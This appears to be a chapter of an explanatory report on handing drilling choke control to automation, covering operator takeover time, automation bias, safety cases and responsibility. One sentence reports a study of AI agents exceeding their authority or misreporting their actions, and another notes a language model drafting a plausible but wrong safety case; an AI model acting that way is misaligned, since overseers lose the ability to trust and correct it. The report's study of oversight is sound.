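The fallback for the constructed well only holds the pressure until the driller takes over, so the system still depends on a person, possibly during a fault that no test covered. Designers often address this by writing something like "the operator will intervene". They are assuming that the driller will notice the problem, understand it well enough to choose a response, have the means and authority to carry it out, and finish before harm occurs.

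*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) separates the knowledge an overseer needs from the power to intervene. An overseer can have one without the other. A driller who sees the pressure falling may have to radio another company's operator to move the choke. A driller with a stop button may not know to press it because the screen wrongly shows 468.5 bar.

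### A time budget

Time is the easiest requirement to check, because a company can calculate how much there is. Suppose the program wrongly opens the choke while the pumps are stopping, and the well loses 0.5 bar per second:

time available = margin ÷ rate of fall = (468.5 − 460) ÷ 0.5 = 17 seconds

Now suppose the driller takes 12 seconds to notice, 10 to work out the cause and 8 to take over the choke.

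| Time | Driller | Well-bottom pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | Notices the fall | 462.5 bar |
| 17 seconds | Is still working out the cause | 460 bar, the pore pressure |
| 22 seconds | Knows the cause | 457.5 bar |
| 30 seconds | Starts closing the choke | 453.5 bar |

The pressure doesn't recover at once, because friction is still falling. If the choke can add 0.3 bar per second, the well pressure stays below the pore pressure for about 55 seconds. The company therefore can't count this driller as the safeguard against this fault, however skilled they are. It has to rely on the automatic monitor, which responds within five seconds.

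Thirty seconds is not a pessimistic estimate, since research cited by Saghafian and colleagues found that drivers of automated cars often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking control. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025), which draws on accidents, published research and expert interviews, reports that it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. Neither figure comes from drillers at a choke, so a company should time its own crews. It should also plan for the slow responses, because if the average is 30 seconds, many people take longer. Boeing's assumption that pilots would deal with MCAS in about four seconds shows how dangerous an optimistic figure can be.

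Other faults in the same well leave very different amounts of time to step in. The last column assumes an alarm that sounds when the pressure is 2 bar below target.

| Fault | Time until 460 bar | Time left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Program opens the choke while the pumps stop | 17 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Program leaves the back pressure at 15 bar while the pumps stop | 42.5 seconds | 32.5 seconds |
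| Back-pressure gauge drifts upwards by 10 bar in an hour | 51 minutes | 39 minutes |

The alarm helps little with the fastest fault. It is essential for the drifting gauge, because the usual display never looks wrong, but it works only if it uses a second gauge. The company can also change the process to give the driller more time. If the equipment prevents the choke from opening while the pumps are slowing, the fault in the first row can do no more harm than the one in the second, and the driller has 42.5 seconds instead of 17.

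### Hard tasks and little practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why better automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave operators the rest, along with the job of monitoring the automation. When the automation fails, conditions are usually abnormal, so operators need more skill than usual, but they no longer do the daily work that kept their skills fresh. As Johnsen and Park summarise it, more automation means that operators need more training for interventions that happen less often.

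The more reliable a program is, the less practice people get at taking over from it. Suppose a rig makes 500 pipe connections a year, the program hands back control once in 500 connections, and four drillers share the work. Each driller then takes over about once every four years. If the supplier makes the program ten times more reliable, each takes over about once every 40 years, so most would do so once in their career or never.

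In *Designing for human performance is key to ensure AI deployments are safe* (2024), Teigen and Dørum of Norway's offshore regulator apply a related idea, the "leftover principle", to drilling. They describe two kinds of task that automation leaves to people: small jobs that aren't worth automating, and handling situations too complex or rare to automate. These tasks don't give a driller enough regular contact with the process to keep an accurate picture of it. Teigen and Dørum recommend that designers start from what people can do well, and not assume that people can adapt to whatever is left.

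### Experiments on watching and being advised

Supervisors tend to watch a reliable machine less closely (complacency) and to accept a machine's answer without looking for contrary evidence (automation bias).

People find it hard to stay vigilant for long, even without a reliable machine to make them complacent. *Human in the Loop* (Kvalo, Duarte and Laird, 2024) describes classic experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who investigated why wartime radar and sonar operators missed faint signals late in their shifts. Detection fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent after 15 to 30 minutes and continued to decline, which matters for drillers because their shifts last many hours.

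Some of the best evidence on automation bias in setting operating parameters comes from intensive care. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested how much advice changed the doses that 86 doctors chose for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 cases on a computer. Some cases came with no advice, while others came with the doses other doctors had given, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation plus an explanation of which patient data had influenced it most.

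| Information shown | Average shift in fluid dose | Average shift in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml per hour (not statistically significant) | 0.04 micrograms per kg per minute (not statistically significant) |
| AI recommendation | 90 ml per hour | 0.05 micrograms per kg per minute |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 ml per hour | 0.05 micrograms per kg per minute |

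A shift of 90 ml per hour would add up to more than two litres over a day, so the advice mattered. The explanation had no measurable further effect. The experiment measured how much the advice influenced the doses. It could not determine whether the advice improved them, because nobody knows the correct dose in sepsis. Such influence is harmful only when the advice is wrong.

In a 2025 follow-up, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 doctors each treated six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose their doses, saw a recommendation that was sometimes deliberately wrong, and then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended dose automatically. Making that last decision is close to the job of supervising closed-loop software.

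Two of the six recommendations each doctor saw were dangerously high or low. The doctors stopped 83 percent of these and let through about 13 of 76. The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92 percent, but that figure includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. The doctors also stopped 29 percent of the safe recommendations.

At those two rates, most stops are needless when errors are rare. Suppose 10 recommendations in 1,000 are unsafe and the doctors behave as they did in the experiment. They would stop about eight of the unsafe ones and 287 of the safe ones, or roughly 35 needless stops for every useful one. In practice, they would probably learn to stop fewer recommendations of both kinds.

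The experiment also made errors unusually easy to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the doctors were under no time pressure. They knew that nobody had yet tried the software on current patients, and they chose their own dose before seeing its advice. Doctors on a busy ward have few of these advantages, so 83 percent is probably closer to an upper limit than to a typical figure for errors of this kind.

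Usable eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors gives some idea of how they caught the errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, reports an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The doctors did not look significantly more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. They also did not look back much at the patient's chart or monitor. One plausible explanation is that they compared the advice with a dose they already had in mind. A supervisor who never chooses a dose would not have one to compare.

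How often people catch wrong AI advice varies greatly with the task. The 2023 dosing paper cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10 percent disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. *AI Support Shifts Antibiotic Switching Decisions*, a trade report on a 2025 study, reports that UK clinicians often disregarded incorrect advice about when to switch patients from intravenous to oral antibiotics, though they rarely opened the explanations.

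The worst errors made by language-model agents may also be the hardest to spot. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, asked 73 experienced users about failures such as an agent exceeding its authority or misreporting its actions. Users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. Those who had already experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than those who hadn't, which is a reason to show operators real examples. However, the study collected users' opinions and didn't test whether they would catch the failures.

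### From the laboratory to the rig

A driller differs from these participants in ways that could help or hurt. Trained operators know the process, have colleagues nearby and can hear the equipment. Saghafian and colleagues review research on remote ship monitoring, which found that experienced operators were better at judging situations and avoiding unnecessary interventions. But experience gave doctors little protection from automation bias. In the dosing experiment, years of practice made almost no difference to how closely they followed the AI, and in the simulation, senior doctors were not significantly better than junior ones at stopping unsafe doses.

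Faults are also far more frequent in experiments than in real work. A participant who meets two errors in 45 minutes is on the alert, whereas a driller may supervise for months without seeing one. Laboratory results are therefore good evidence that trained people have these weaknesses, but they do not reliably predict how often a particular crew will miss a particular fault.

A company can measure how often its own crews miss a fault by inserting unannounced faults during simulator sessions. By the 3 ÷ r rule, a crew that catches 30 out of 30 has shown with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. To show that it misses fewer than one in 100, it would have to catch 300 out of 300. Few companies will run that many, so few can justify crediting a person with the 99 percent reliability they might expect from a protection layer.

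### What people on automated drilling projects report

*Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) analysed interviews with 27 people involved in two Norwegian drilling automation projects, including rig crews, human factors specialists, and people from suppliers and oil companies. The interviews revealed problems with all four requirements for stepping in.

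"Too many alarms" was a common complaint. New systems added alarms, and the projects had not always budgeted for integrating them with the old ones. In one arrangement, the screens, the process control and the robots came from three suppliers, each with its own logic. Operators sometimes couldn't tell what the automation was doing or why, and some switched it off or left it unused when it would have worked well.

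The most worrying finding was that systems turned themselves off when they reached their operating limits, leaving the operator to decide what to do next with a poor understanding of the situation. Crews wanted to practise for this in simulators, but training came late and companies considered simulators expensive. Some suppliers thought nobody would need training once robots had arrived. Companies had sent untrained people offshore to use the systems because of crew rotations and staffing problems.

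There were also better examples. One supplier built a full-scale test site where crews could practise taking over from the robots, and in one project a team visited the rigs to see how people used the system. Holen and colleagues rely on interviews from two projects, which can show that these problems occur, but not how common they are or how many incidents they cause. They also cite a 2013 simulator study in which drillers made more errors as automation increased, which suggests that the complaints reflect more than a dislike of new equipment.

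A faulty display can mislead even an attentive crew. In an incident described by Kvalo and colleagues, who work for a pressure-drilling company, a flow meter's software treated any reading above 3,000 gallons per minute as bad data and reported it as zero. When mud came out of the well faster than that, the crew saw no flow, concluded that the choke had plugged, and were late to raise the back pressure.

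The same paper warns that a routine can become automatic in people too. Before each connection, the driller calls "pumps off" and waits for the pressure-control operator to repeat it. After enough repetitions, a driller may keep slowing the pumps even if the reply is "hold". This kind of spoken check therefore needs an occasional deliberate "hold" to keep working.

### Three scenarios and a temporary safe state

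Rodica Mihai and colleagues at the research institute NORCE took up the same problems in 2026. Havtil, the Norwegian regulator, describes the three "what if" scenarios in their article:

- An autonomous drilling system makes decisions from uncertain data, and the drillers have too little insight into it to intervene in time.
- An operator supervises AI-based pressure control but loses track of the situation because the basis for its decisions isn't visible enough.
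- A planning tool built on a language model produces a plan with errors, and people misuse it because they don't understand its limitations.

All three scenarios could occur in the constructed well. In the second, the screen might show 15 bar of back pressure and a calculated 468.5 bar at the bottom, but not that the friction figure is six hours old. In the third, a person may have hours to step in, but no alarm will sound, because a wrong limit in a plan looks just like a right one. The scenarios are illustrations and do not measure how often these events happen. They are most useful as a script for simulator exercises.

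NORCE's main answer to the takeover problem is Safe Mode Management. When the automation can't continue, it moves the process to a temporary safe state and holds it there while the operator works out what has happened, rather than shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator. An earlier paper from the institute, *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* (2021), describes this as the third of three layers of protection, after limits on commands and automatic detection and recovery from faults. The paper acknowledges that the driller's awareness "may be very low" while the system is in control, which is more realistic than assuming an alert driller.

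In the constructed well, the fallback rule provides such a state, although it leaves only 2.5 bar of margin when the pumps are off. How long the state stays safe depends on what else is going wrong. If a little gas then lowers the pressure by 0.1 bar per minute, the margin lasts 25 minutes, which is enough for a driller who needs ten. If the pressure falls by 0.5 bar per minute, the margin lasts only five minutes. The screen should therefore show the time remaining, the reason for the switch and the last few commands. If the driller hasn't taken over when the time runs out, the separate protection layer should seal the well.

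The evidence for Safe Mode Management in pressure control is limited. The 2021 paper tested its autonomous system in a virtual rig and excluded managed pressure drilling from its scope. But the principle is sound, and it addresses the sudden switch-offs that Holen and colleagues heard about. A company adopting it should test whether drillers make better decisions after a hold than after an abrupt handover, which would be simple to do in a simulator.

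### Which remedies help

Teigen and Dørum recommend showing uncertainty, and users ask for it. *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems* reports interviews about AI advice on doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. One pharmacist wanted to hear of something like a 95 percent chance of overdosing before changing a dose, and to know the basis for the figure. But users' requests are weak evidence of what helps them. In both intensive care experiments, doctors' ratings of the explanations were unrelated to how much they used them.

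Those experiments tested explanations rather than statements of uncertainty. Nagendran and colleagues also showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe advice for each patient, so the explanations had little chance of exposing an error. The flow meter is a better guide. If it had displayed "Above 3,000, out of range" instead of "0", the crew could have seen that the flow was too high for the meter to measure. For the well, a display of "468.5 bar, could be 464 to 473" is useful, but a reading from a second gauge is better still, because the program's estimate of its own uncertainty may be wrong.

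Better alarms help with the time budget by shortening the time it takes to notice a problem. Kvalo and colleagues recommend combining sounds and lights, giving different alarms a different pitch, and using the same alarms on every rig. They also want the system to announce any change in its own state, so that a driller doesn't act as if it were still in the previous one. The evidence for these recommendations comes mostly from accidents and interviews. DigiWells (2025), a Norwegian research programme, reports that on more than 1,000 North Sea wells with an early-warning system, 9 percent needed a technical sidetrack (a new hole drilled around a problem) instead of 30 percent. But these figures come from the system's developers, who have commercialised it, and the wells may have differed in other ways.

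Practising manual control is the most direct answer to Bainbridge. Airline pilots must complete set simulator exercises at fixed intervals, both with and without the automation, and Kvalo and colleagues want the same for drilling. Practice on the real well is cheaper but limited. If the drillers on the constructed rig made one connection in ten by hand, each of the four would make 12 or 13 a year. They should do this only when the well has plenty of margin, so they would be practising normal connections. They also need to practise handling abnormal ones, which simulators can reproduce. The drillers also need to learn how the automation itself works, including how it behaves at its limits.

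Mackworth's results support rotating the watch, but there is little direct evidence for it on rigs. Changing over every 30 minutes would mean 24 changes in a 12-hour shift, and the new person would have to catch up each time. It may be more practical to have a second person watch only during pipe connections, when the program makes its largest adjustments, and rely on alarms the rest of the time.

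Kvalo and colleagues go further, proposing that the driller act as pilot and the pressure-control operator as co-pilot, each calling out actions and checking the other's. Their company's business gives them an interest in keeping that operator, but the hospital simulation offers some support for independent checking, since requests for a second opinion account for the rise from 83 to 92 percent. Colleagues can also mislead, as when two junior doctors gave way to the "nurse" who argued for the unsafe dose.

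A second person monitoring the system helps most when the two people's misses have no shared cause. If each independently misses 17 percent of errors, both miss about 3 percent. If half of each person's misses come from a shared cause, such as one faulty gauge shown on both screens, both miss about 9 percent. A second person with a separate gauge therefore helps much more than one looking at the same gauge, and software can compare the two gauges without fatigue.

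For the well, the company should start with the second gauge, a few distinct alarms and the temporary safe state, because these reduce the demands on the driller. Simulator practice should come next, because a person will still have to handle some faults.

### Safety or the appearance of it

Some safety researchers see people as the part of the system that copes when plans fail. Kvalo and colleagues point out that crews on many wells deal with surprises without incident, and that accident records leave these successes out. On Mærsk Gallant, the driller noticed two falling pressures and understood that the automatic choke had gone wrong. No designer can list every such situation in advance, and a person can use evidence that the program never receives.

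Others doubt that a supervisor adds much. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the ability. Oversight can also introduce errors, as it appears to have done when doctors stopped 29 percent of safe doses. Ineffective oversight may even be worse than none if a company relies on it instead of adopting a better safeguard. The supervisor is also a convenient person to blame when an accident happens.

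The safety a supervisor adds can be estimated for a particular process. In the earlier example with fully separate protection, the program's dangerous commands caused one harmful event in 1,000 years. A supervisor who independently caught 83 percent of those commands would reduce this to one in about 5,900 years. But if half of the dangerous commands take effect too quickly for anyone to respond, the figure is only one in about 1,700 years. The benefit is smaller still if the supervisor and the protection rely on the same gauge.

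Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for oversight. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person recognises a bad output and decides whether to override it. The third aim is for the person and the software together to do better than either would alone. Drillers can reasonably manage a handover if the equipment detects the fault and holds a safe state long enough, but expecting them to spot a wrong back pressure by eye during a connection is unrealistic.

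People may oversee automated systems more effectively when they have more time to act. At an industry panel that Drilling Contractor reported in September 2026, one speaker described staff moving from making individual decisions to deciding how aggressive or conservative the automated systems should be. For the constructed well, an engineer would review the fracture estimate before each section, and someone would check each week how often the limits changed a command. Neither task requires a fast reaction, and either could uncover a fault that the driller would have only 17 seconds to correct.

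## Making and judging the safety case

The company in the constructed example now has a hazard analysis, a set of limits, test results and a plan for the driller. Somebody has to decide whether these justify letting the program set the back pressure. Many hazardous industries base that decision on a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) point out in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that writing one also helps expose unstated assumptions.

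A safety case consists of claims about what has to be true, evidence in the form of test results and records, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims. A folder of test reports contains no argument, so a reader can't tell whether the tests are relevant to the decision.

### A sketch for the choke program

The top claim for the well could be that the program can set the back pressure during pipe connections with no more than one harmful event expected in 1,000 years. The claim needs conditions:

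- The pressure stays at least 8.5 bar from the pore and fracture pressures throughout the open hole when the program is on target.
- Friction at full flow is between 10 and 14 bar, and the pumps take at least 60 seconds to stop.
- The software version, gauges and choke are the ones the company tested.
- A trained driller is on duty, and no other program is changing the pressure.

The first condition excludes a well with the weak layer halfway down, because the program's usual pressure of 27 bar would break that layer. Such a well needs different settings and its own safety case.

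| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards: the company knows which commands are dangerous | People who know the rock, the rig and the software examined each command in each pump state | Hazard analysis, reviews of past incidents |
| Limits: a dangerous command rarely causes harm | The limits, the fallback and the protection layer don't rely on the program's sensors | 300 deliberate faults, valve tests |
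| Performance: the program rarely gives a dangerous command | It ran without failure under the stated conditions | 300 closed-loop connections |
| Supervision: the driller can take over in time | The fallback keeps the well safe for longer than the driller needs | Timed simulator sessions |
| Change: closed-loop control stops when a condition fails | Someone or something checks every condition | Mud measurements, update and maintenance records |

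The figure of one harmful event in 1,000 years assumes one dangerous command every ten years and a protection layer that misses 1 percent of such commands. But by the zero-failure bound, 300 connections without a failure show only that fewer than one in 100 goes wrong. A rig that makes 500 connections a year could produce up to five dangerous commands a year, which would mean one harmful event every 20 years with the same protection layer. Supporting the original figure by testing alone would take 15,000 connections without a failure. The company can collect more evidence, improve the protection or make a weaker claim, such as one that covers only the next 300 connections.

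### Where a reviewer should press

The supervision claim assumes, without testing, that the well loses pressure slowly enough for the driller to take over. The fallback leaves 2.5 bar of margin with the pumps off. If the slowest driller in the simulator took 12 minutes to take over, the claim holds only if the well loses less than about 0.2 bar a minute. The simulator sessions can't confirm that rate, because whoever ran them chose it. The reviewer should ask for records from nearby wells, or insist that the case rely on the protection layer instead of the driller when gas enters faster.

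Evidence can also come from the wrong operating range. Suppose the company wants to reuse the safety case in a narrower hole, where friction at full flow is 20 bar. When the pumps stop over 60 seconds, friction falls by 0.33 bar per second instead of 0.2. If the program wrongly opens the choke at 0.3 bar per second, the well loses 3.2 bar in the five seconds before the fallback takes over, up from 2.5 bar. A monitor that acts at 462.5 bar would let the pressure fall to 459.3 bar, below the pore pressure. Even if all 300 fault tests were genuine, they would provide no evidence about this hole.

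Two safeguards that can fail from the same cause are harder to spot, because they usually appear in different parts of the case, each with its own evidence. For example, the limits and the driller may depend on the same pump-speed sensor. The reviewer can look for such links by tracing each safeguard back to its sensors, power supply, software and installer.

### Decisions that nobody can fully specify

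Engineers can test a conventional controller against its specification. Habli and colleagues observe that developers of critical medical software, such as infusion pump controls, have defined its functions tightly to keep its behaviour predictable. But when software takes over a professional's decision, nobody can write down the right value for every situation.

Their example is the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses for sepsis. Doctors traditionally aimed for an average blood pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury, giving fluid until it stopped helping and then adding vasopressors. They now doubt that a single target suits every patient, and they debate the balance between the two treatments. The AI Clinician has no target and bases its recommendations on 48 items in the patient's record, so a tester has no agreed answer to compare them with. A program can meet its specification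 and still harm a patient in a situation the specification left out.

It is easier to specify what would be unacceptable. Festor and colleagues did this for the same program by defining four hazards, and for the well, the limits are the pore and fracture pressures. But a safety case built this way supports only the claim that the program avoids the listed dangers. It doesn't show that the list is complete or that the program chooses the best value.

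Professionals also use judgement they have never had to write down. Habli and colleagues give the example of a doctor who ignores a wildly abnormal blood result because the laboratory may have made a mistake. Doctors also tend to leave a treatment alone, which is sometimes a fault. The AI Clinician does not use earlier states when it makes a recommendation, so it could propose a sudden change in vasopressor dose that goes against usual practice. An engineer who notices this can limit the size of each change. If nobody notices such a gap, the program's behaviour depends on whatever its training happened to produce.

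The user of a simple tool knows the rules for using it and when to break them. Software that takes over the task must be given the exceptions as well as the rules, such as when a car may cross to the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) found that most existing standards had little or nothing on autonomy or uncertainty.

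For the well, the company could ask its drillers to explain each time they have departed from the usual back pressure. Some of their reasons will become requirements. Others, such as an unfamiliar vibration in the floor, will depend on something the program can't sense. In those cases, the company should keep a person involved in the decision or narrow the operating envelope.

The result also depends on the people and equipment around the software. The AI Clinician adds little if a doctor works out the dose independently, and a doctor who accepts its advice without checking it adds little protection. Nurses also adjust treatment from minute to minute, but the program makes a recommendation only every four hours. Habli and colleagues conclude that nobody can assure the software in isolation, because "the system being assured now includes the clinician".

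The software also changes how those people work, which can invalidate assumptions in the safety case. Simulator results from drillers with ten years of manual practice may not apply to a later crew that learned the job with the software running. Habli and colleagues therefore want developers to keep updating the safety case with data from actual use.

### AMLAS and SACE

Two methods from the University of York help developers build such a case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, deal with a single machine-learning component. Suppose the choke program uses a learned model to estimate friction. The six stages of AMLAS would then require the company to:

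1. Define the model's role in the larger system.
2. Turn the well's safety requirements into requirements for the model.
3. Show that the data suit those requirements, for example by including thick mud and pump restarts.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made in training.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers didn't use.
6. Check that it still meets the requirements once it is part of the program.

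The second stage prevents the common mistake of accepting a model because its average error is small. If the model is exactly right in 90 readings out of 100 and wrong by 5 bar in the other ten, its average error is only 0.5 bar. But those ten readings may all come when the pumps restart, so the company needs a limit on the largest error at that moment.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the component that recognises pedestrians in an emergency braking system, and reports that the method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes AMLAS as guidance for offline supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. This leaves a significant gap for delegated decisions, because a policy that learns from rewards, like those at the Fadhili gas plant, has no such answers. Its developers need further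 evidence about the reward and the simulator.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues updated in July 2026, covers the whole autonomous system. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage, iterative method for environments that are complex but known. The stages include defining the operating context, finding hazardous scenarios, managing failures and dealing with operation outside the intended context. For the well, a company following SACE would plan for gas in the mud even if the friction model had passed every test. A company with a learned component needs both methods, and neither replaces ordinary safety engineering. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, also from York, write in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomy doesn't subvert existing safety processes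 but that engineers must supplement them.

### What standards and regulators ask for

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety functions, such as an automatic shutdown. It grades them by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and higher levels require stricter methods for specifying, writing and checking software. A shutdown that fails on 1 percent of demands is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

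The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, was still in force in late 2026. The software part of the third edition reached the final-draft stage in June 2026, according to the IEC, which publishes the standard. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

According to a draft scope from BSI, the British standards body, the new edition would apply directly to class I AI software, which engineers can develop and review using existing safety standards. It would apply to class II software, which needs extra methods, only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. In May 2026, DIN, the German standards institute, still listed that document as a project in its entry *Artificial intelligence*. Until both documents are in force, a supplier that says its learned policy "complies with IEC 61508" needs to be questioned closely about which edition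 and which parts of the product the statement covers.

ISO's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), distinguishes AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that protects AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The choke program belongs in the second category, which is the easiest to assure because the safety case depends mostly on the conventional equipment.

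That approach is harder to apply to a patient, because stopping treatment may be as dangerous as continuing it. In September 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration finalized its guidance on physiological closed-loop devices, which measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. The guidance recommends that manufacturers address sensor faults, delays in the body's response, differences between patients and a fallback mode. It also covers users' loss of awareness and skill, and the credibility of any computer model of a patient used in testing. These recommendations are not binding, but they make a good checklist for industrial software too.

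The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adjusts its expectations to how much the software does. Its first guidance on machine learning covered Level 1, in which software assists a person. A 2024 edition added Level 2, in which people and software work as a team. That edition doesn't cover more independent software (Level 3) or reinforcement learning, so it would leave out many learned policies that set values in closed-loop mode. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications.

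### How much credit a safeguard can have

The assurance company DNV reviewed how to manage the risks of AI in a report for Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil. The report, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), describes four strategies. A company can provide independent controls that keep the process safe, provide independent safety functions that shut it down, restrict the operation (for example by keeping people out of the area), or develop the control software itself to a high integrity level. Aviation, railways and carmakers rely on the fourth, which is by far the most demanding. Norway's petroleum industry combines the other three and assumes that control software will sometimes fail.

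The report also gives two limits on what a safety case may claim. If developers haven't built the control software to a SIL or an equivalent level, assessors must assume that it will have a dangerous undetected fault more often than once every ten years. If a person has to activate a safeguard, standards recommend assuming it reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most.

For the well, these limits mean that a safety case relying on the driller alone can support, at best, a rate of about one harmful event in 100 years. A company with 20 such rigs should then expect one every five years. Even the factor of ten needs evidence, since the doctors in the intensive care simulation did not achieve it.

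Markussen and colleagues therefore prefer safety functions that trigger automatically from their own sensors. If those sensors measure everything that defines a safe state, the company can argue that a mistake by the AI will trigger a shutdown before it does harm. This argument is harder to apply to the well, because many gauges near the drill bit can't send readings while the pumps are off, so the protection layer would have to infer trouble from the flow of mud. Automating activation may also require new sensors and logic, which the company should include in the cost of the handover.

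According to the report, a manual override is not independent if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI, and a deep understanding of the process usually helps an operator more than understanding the algorithm. DNV found no standards specific to the safe use of AI in the petroleum industry and called for common guidelines. A joint industry project called AIICE is developing such guidelines, according to DNV's *Understanding the safety impact of AI in offshore industries*. Meanwhile, each company has to justify its own approach. Havtil specialists Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025) say that knowledge of the possible consequences in this field is limited.

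### Paperwork without understanding

A company can produce all the documents these methods call for without anyone understanding the system. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that assurance may come to reward producing documents over sound judgement. Boeing, for example, repeatedly documented a test pilot's slow response to MCAS but kept assuming a quick response.

AI could make this worse. Bloomfield warns that a language model can draft a plausible but wrong safety case whose errors reviewers struggle to find. Reviewers who receive a finished draft may also not have the discussions through which people used to discover problems. Suppose a model correctly writes that the fallback took over within five seconds in all 300 fault tests, but the pumps were running steadily in every test. An engineer who had helped plan the tests would probably notice that other pump conditions were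 untested, while someone reading a fluent summary might not.

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until they have to explain it step by step. Bloomfield proposes that decision-makers write a personal statement of what they understand and what they still doubt. Reviews could also include deliberate pauses and questions, plausible arguments with planted flaws, or a requirement to defend the case without AI assistance. Bloomfield describes this work as preliminary, and it includes no trial showing that the measures improve decisions. Planting flaws is still worth trying because it is inexpensive and lets a company measure how well its reviewers work.

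Automation may also help. Bloomfield's team has built a tool that uses formal logic to assemble safety cases from reusable theories. Bloomfield suggests that automatic checks for unused evidence would be useful, and that reviewers could concentrate on whether the theories apply. But understanding a theory well enough to check it may take as much work as reviewing the case itself.

A more established remedy is to search for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false or unsupported by the evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes generic defeaters that reviewers can adapt, and its developers held two workshops to look for more. For the 300 fault tests, one defeater would be "none of these faults occurred while the pumps were stopping". The company can answer it by running new tests or narrowing the claim. If it does neither, the doubt should stay in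 the case, where the person who approves the handover will see it.

The company can also check the safety case's conditions while the program runs. If friction leaves the range of 10 to 14 bar, or the last mud measurement is too old to trust, the fallback takes over and the driller decides what to do next. Zabolotnii proposes related rules for AI agents. An agent may lose authority when its confidence is low, but it always needs an independent check, however confident it is. A missing record counts as an operational failure rather than a paperwork gap.

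These checks compare the safety case with actual conditions in the well, but they cover only those that a sensor can measure, so they don't replace the engineer's review of the fracture estimate before each new section.

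## Deciding who answers for the outcome

If somebody is hurt after a handover, investigators and lawyers will check the safety case to find out who was supposed to prevent it. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety case as a record that assigns duties in advance and later serves as evidence in court. It can protect an engineer who did the work properly or reveal that nobody was assigned a duty. But "responsible" has several meanings, so "the driller was responsible" may be true in one sense and false in the others.

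### Four kinds of responsibility

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four kinds, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. Each has its own test.

| Kind | Test |
|---|---|
| Causing the harm | The act or omission was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm |
| Having the task | The job or duty belongs to the role. It should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with other duties |
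| Deserving blame | The person caused the harm, could have chosen otherwise, could have foreseen it, and fell short of the care others could expect |
| Owing compensation | The law requires payment. For negligence, this takes a duty of care, a breach, and harm that the breach caused and the duty was meant to prevent |

Software can cause harm and be given a task, but according to Porter and colleagues it can't deserve blame or owe money, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as including the transfer of responsibility and accountability, even when the recipient is an AI agent. On Porter and colleagues' account, the agent can receive only the task. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) explains that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned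 and punished, whereas an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless someone has arranged for a person to be.

When a driller sets the back pressure by hand, the first three kinds of responsibility often fall on the driller, and the employer usually pays. Closed-loop control shifts each kind of responsibility differently.

Causal responsibility spreads furthest, because the developer of the hydraulic model, the vendor that sells the program and the integrator that connects it to the rig can all now move the choke without being there. Tasks are divided and new ones are added, since the program chooses the value, the driller supervises, and the employer has to maintain sensors that mattered less before. Blame should follow knowledge and control, but the knowledge is split between the vendor, which mainly knows the software, and the employer, which mainly knows the well. Who pays compensation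 may hardly change, because that depends on existing law and on contracts that the parties may have signed with little thought for software.

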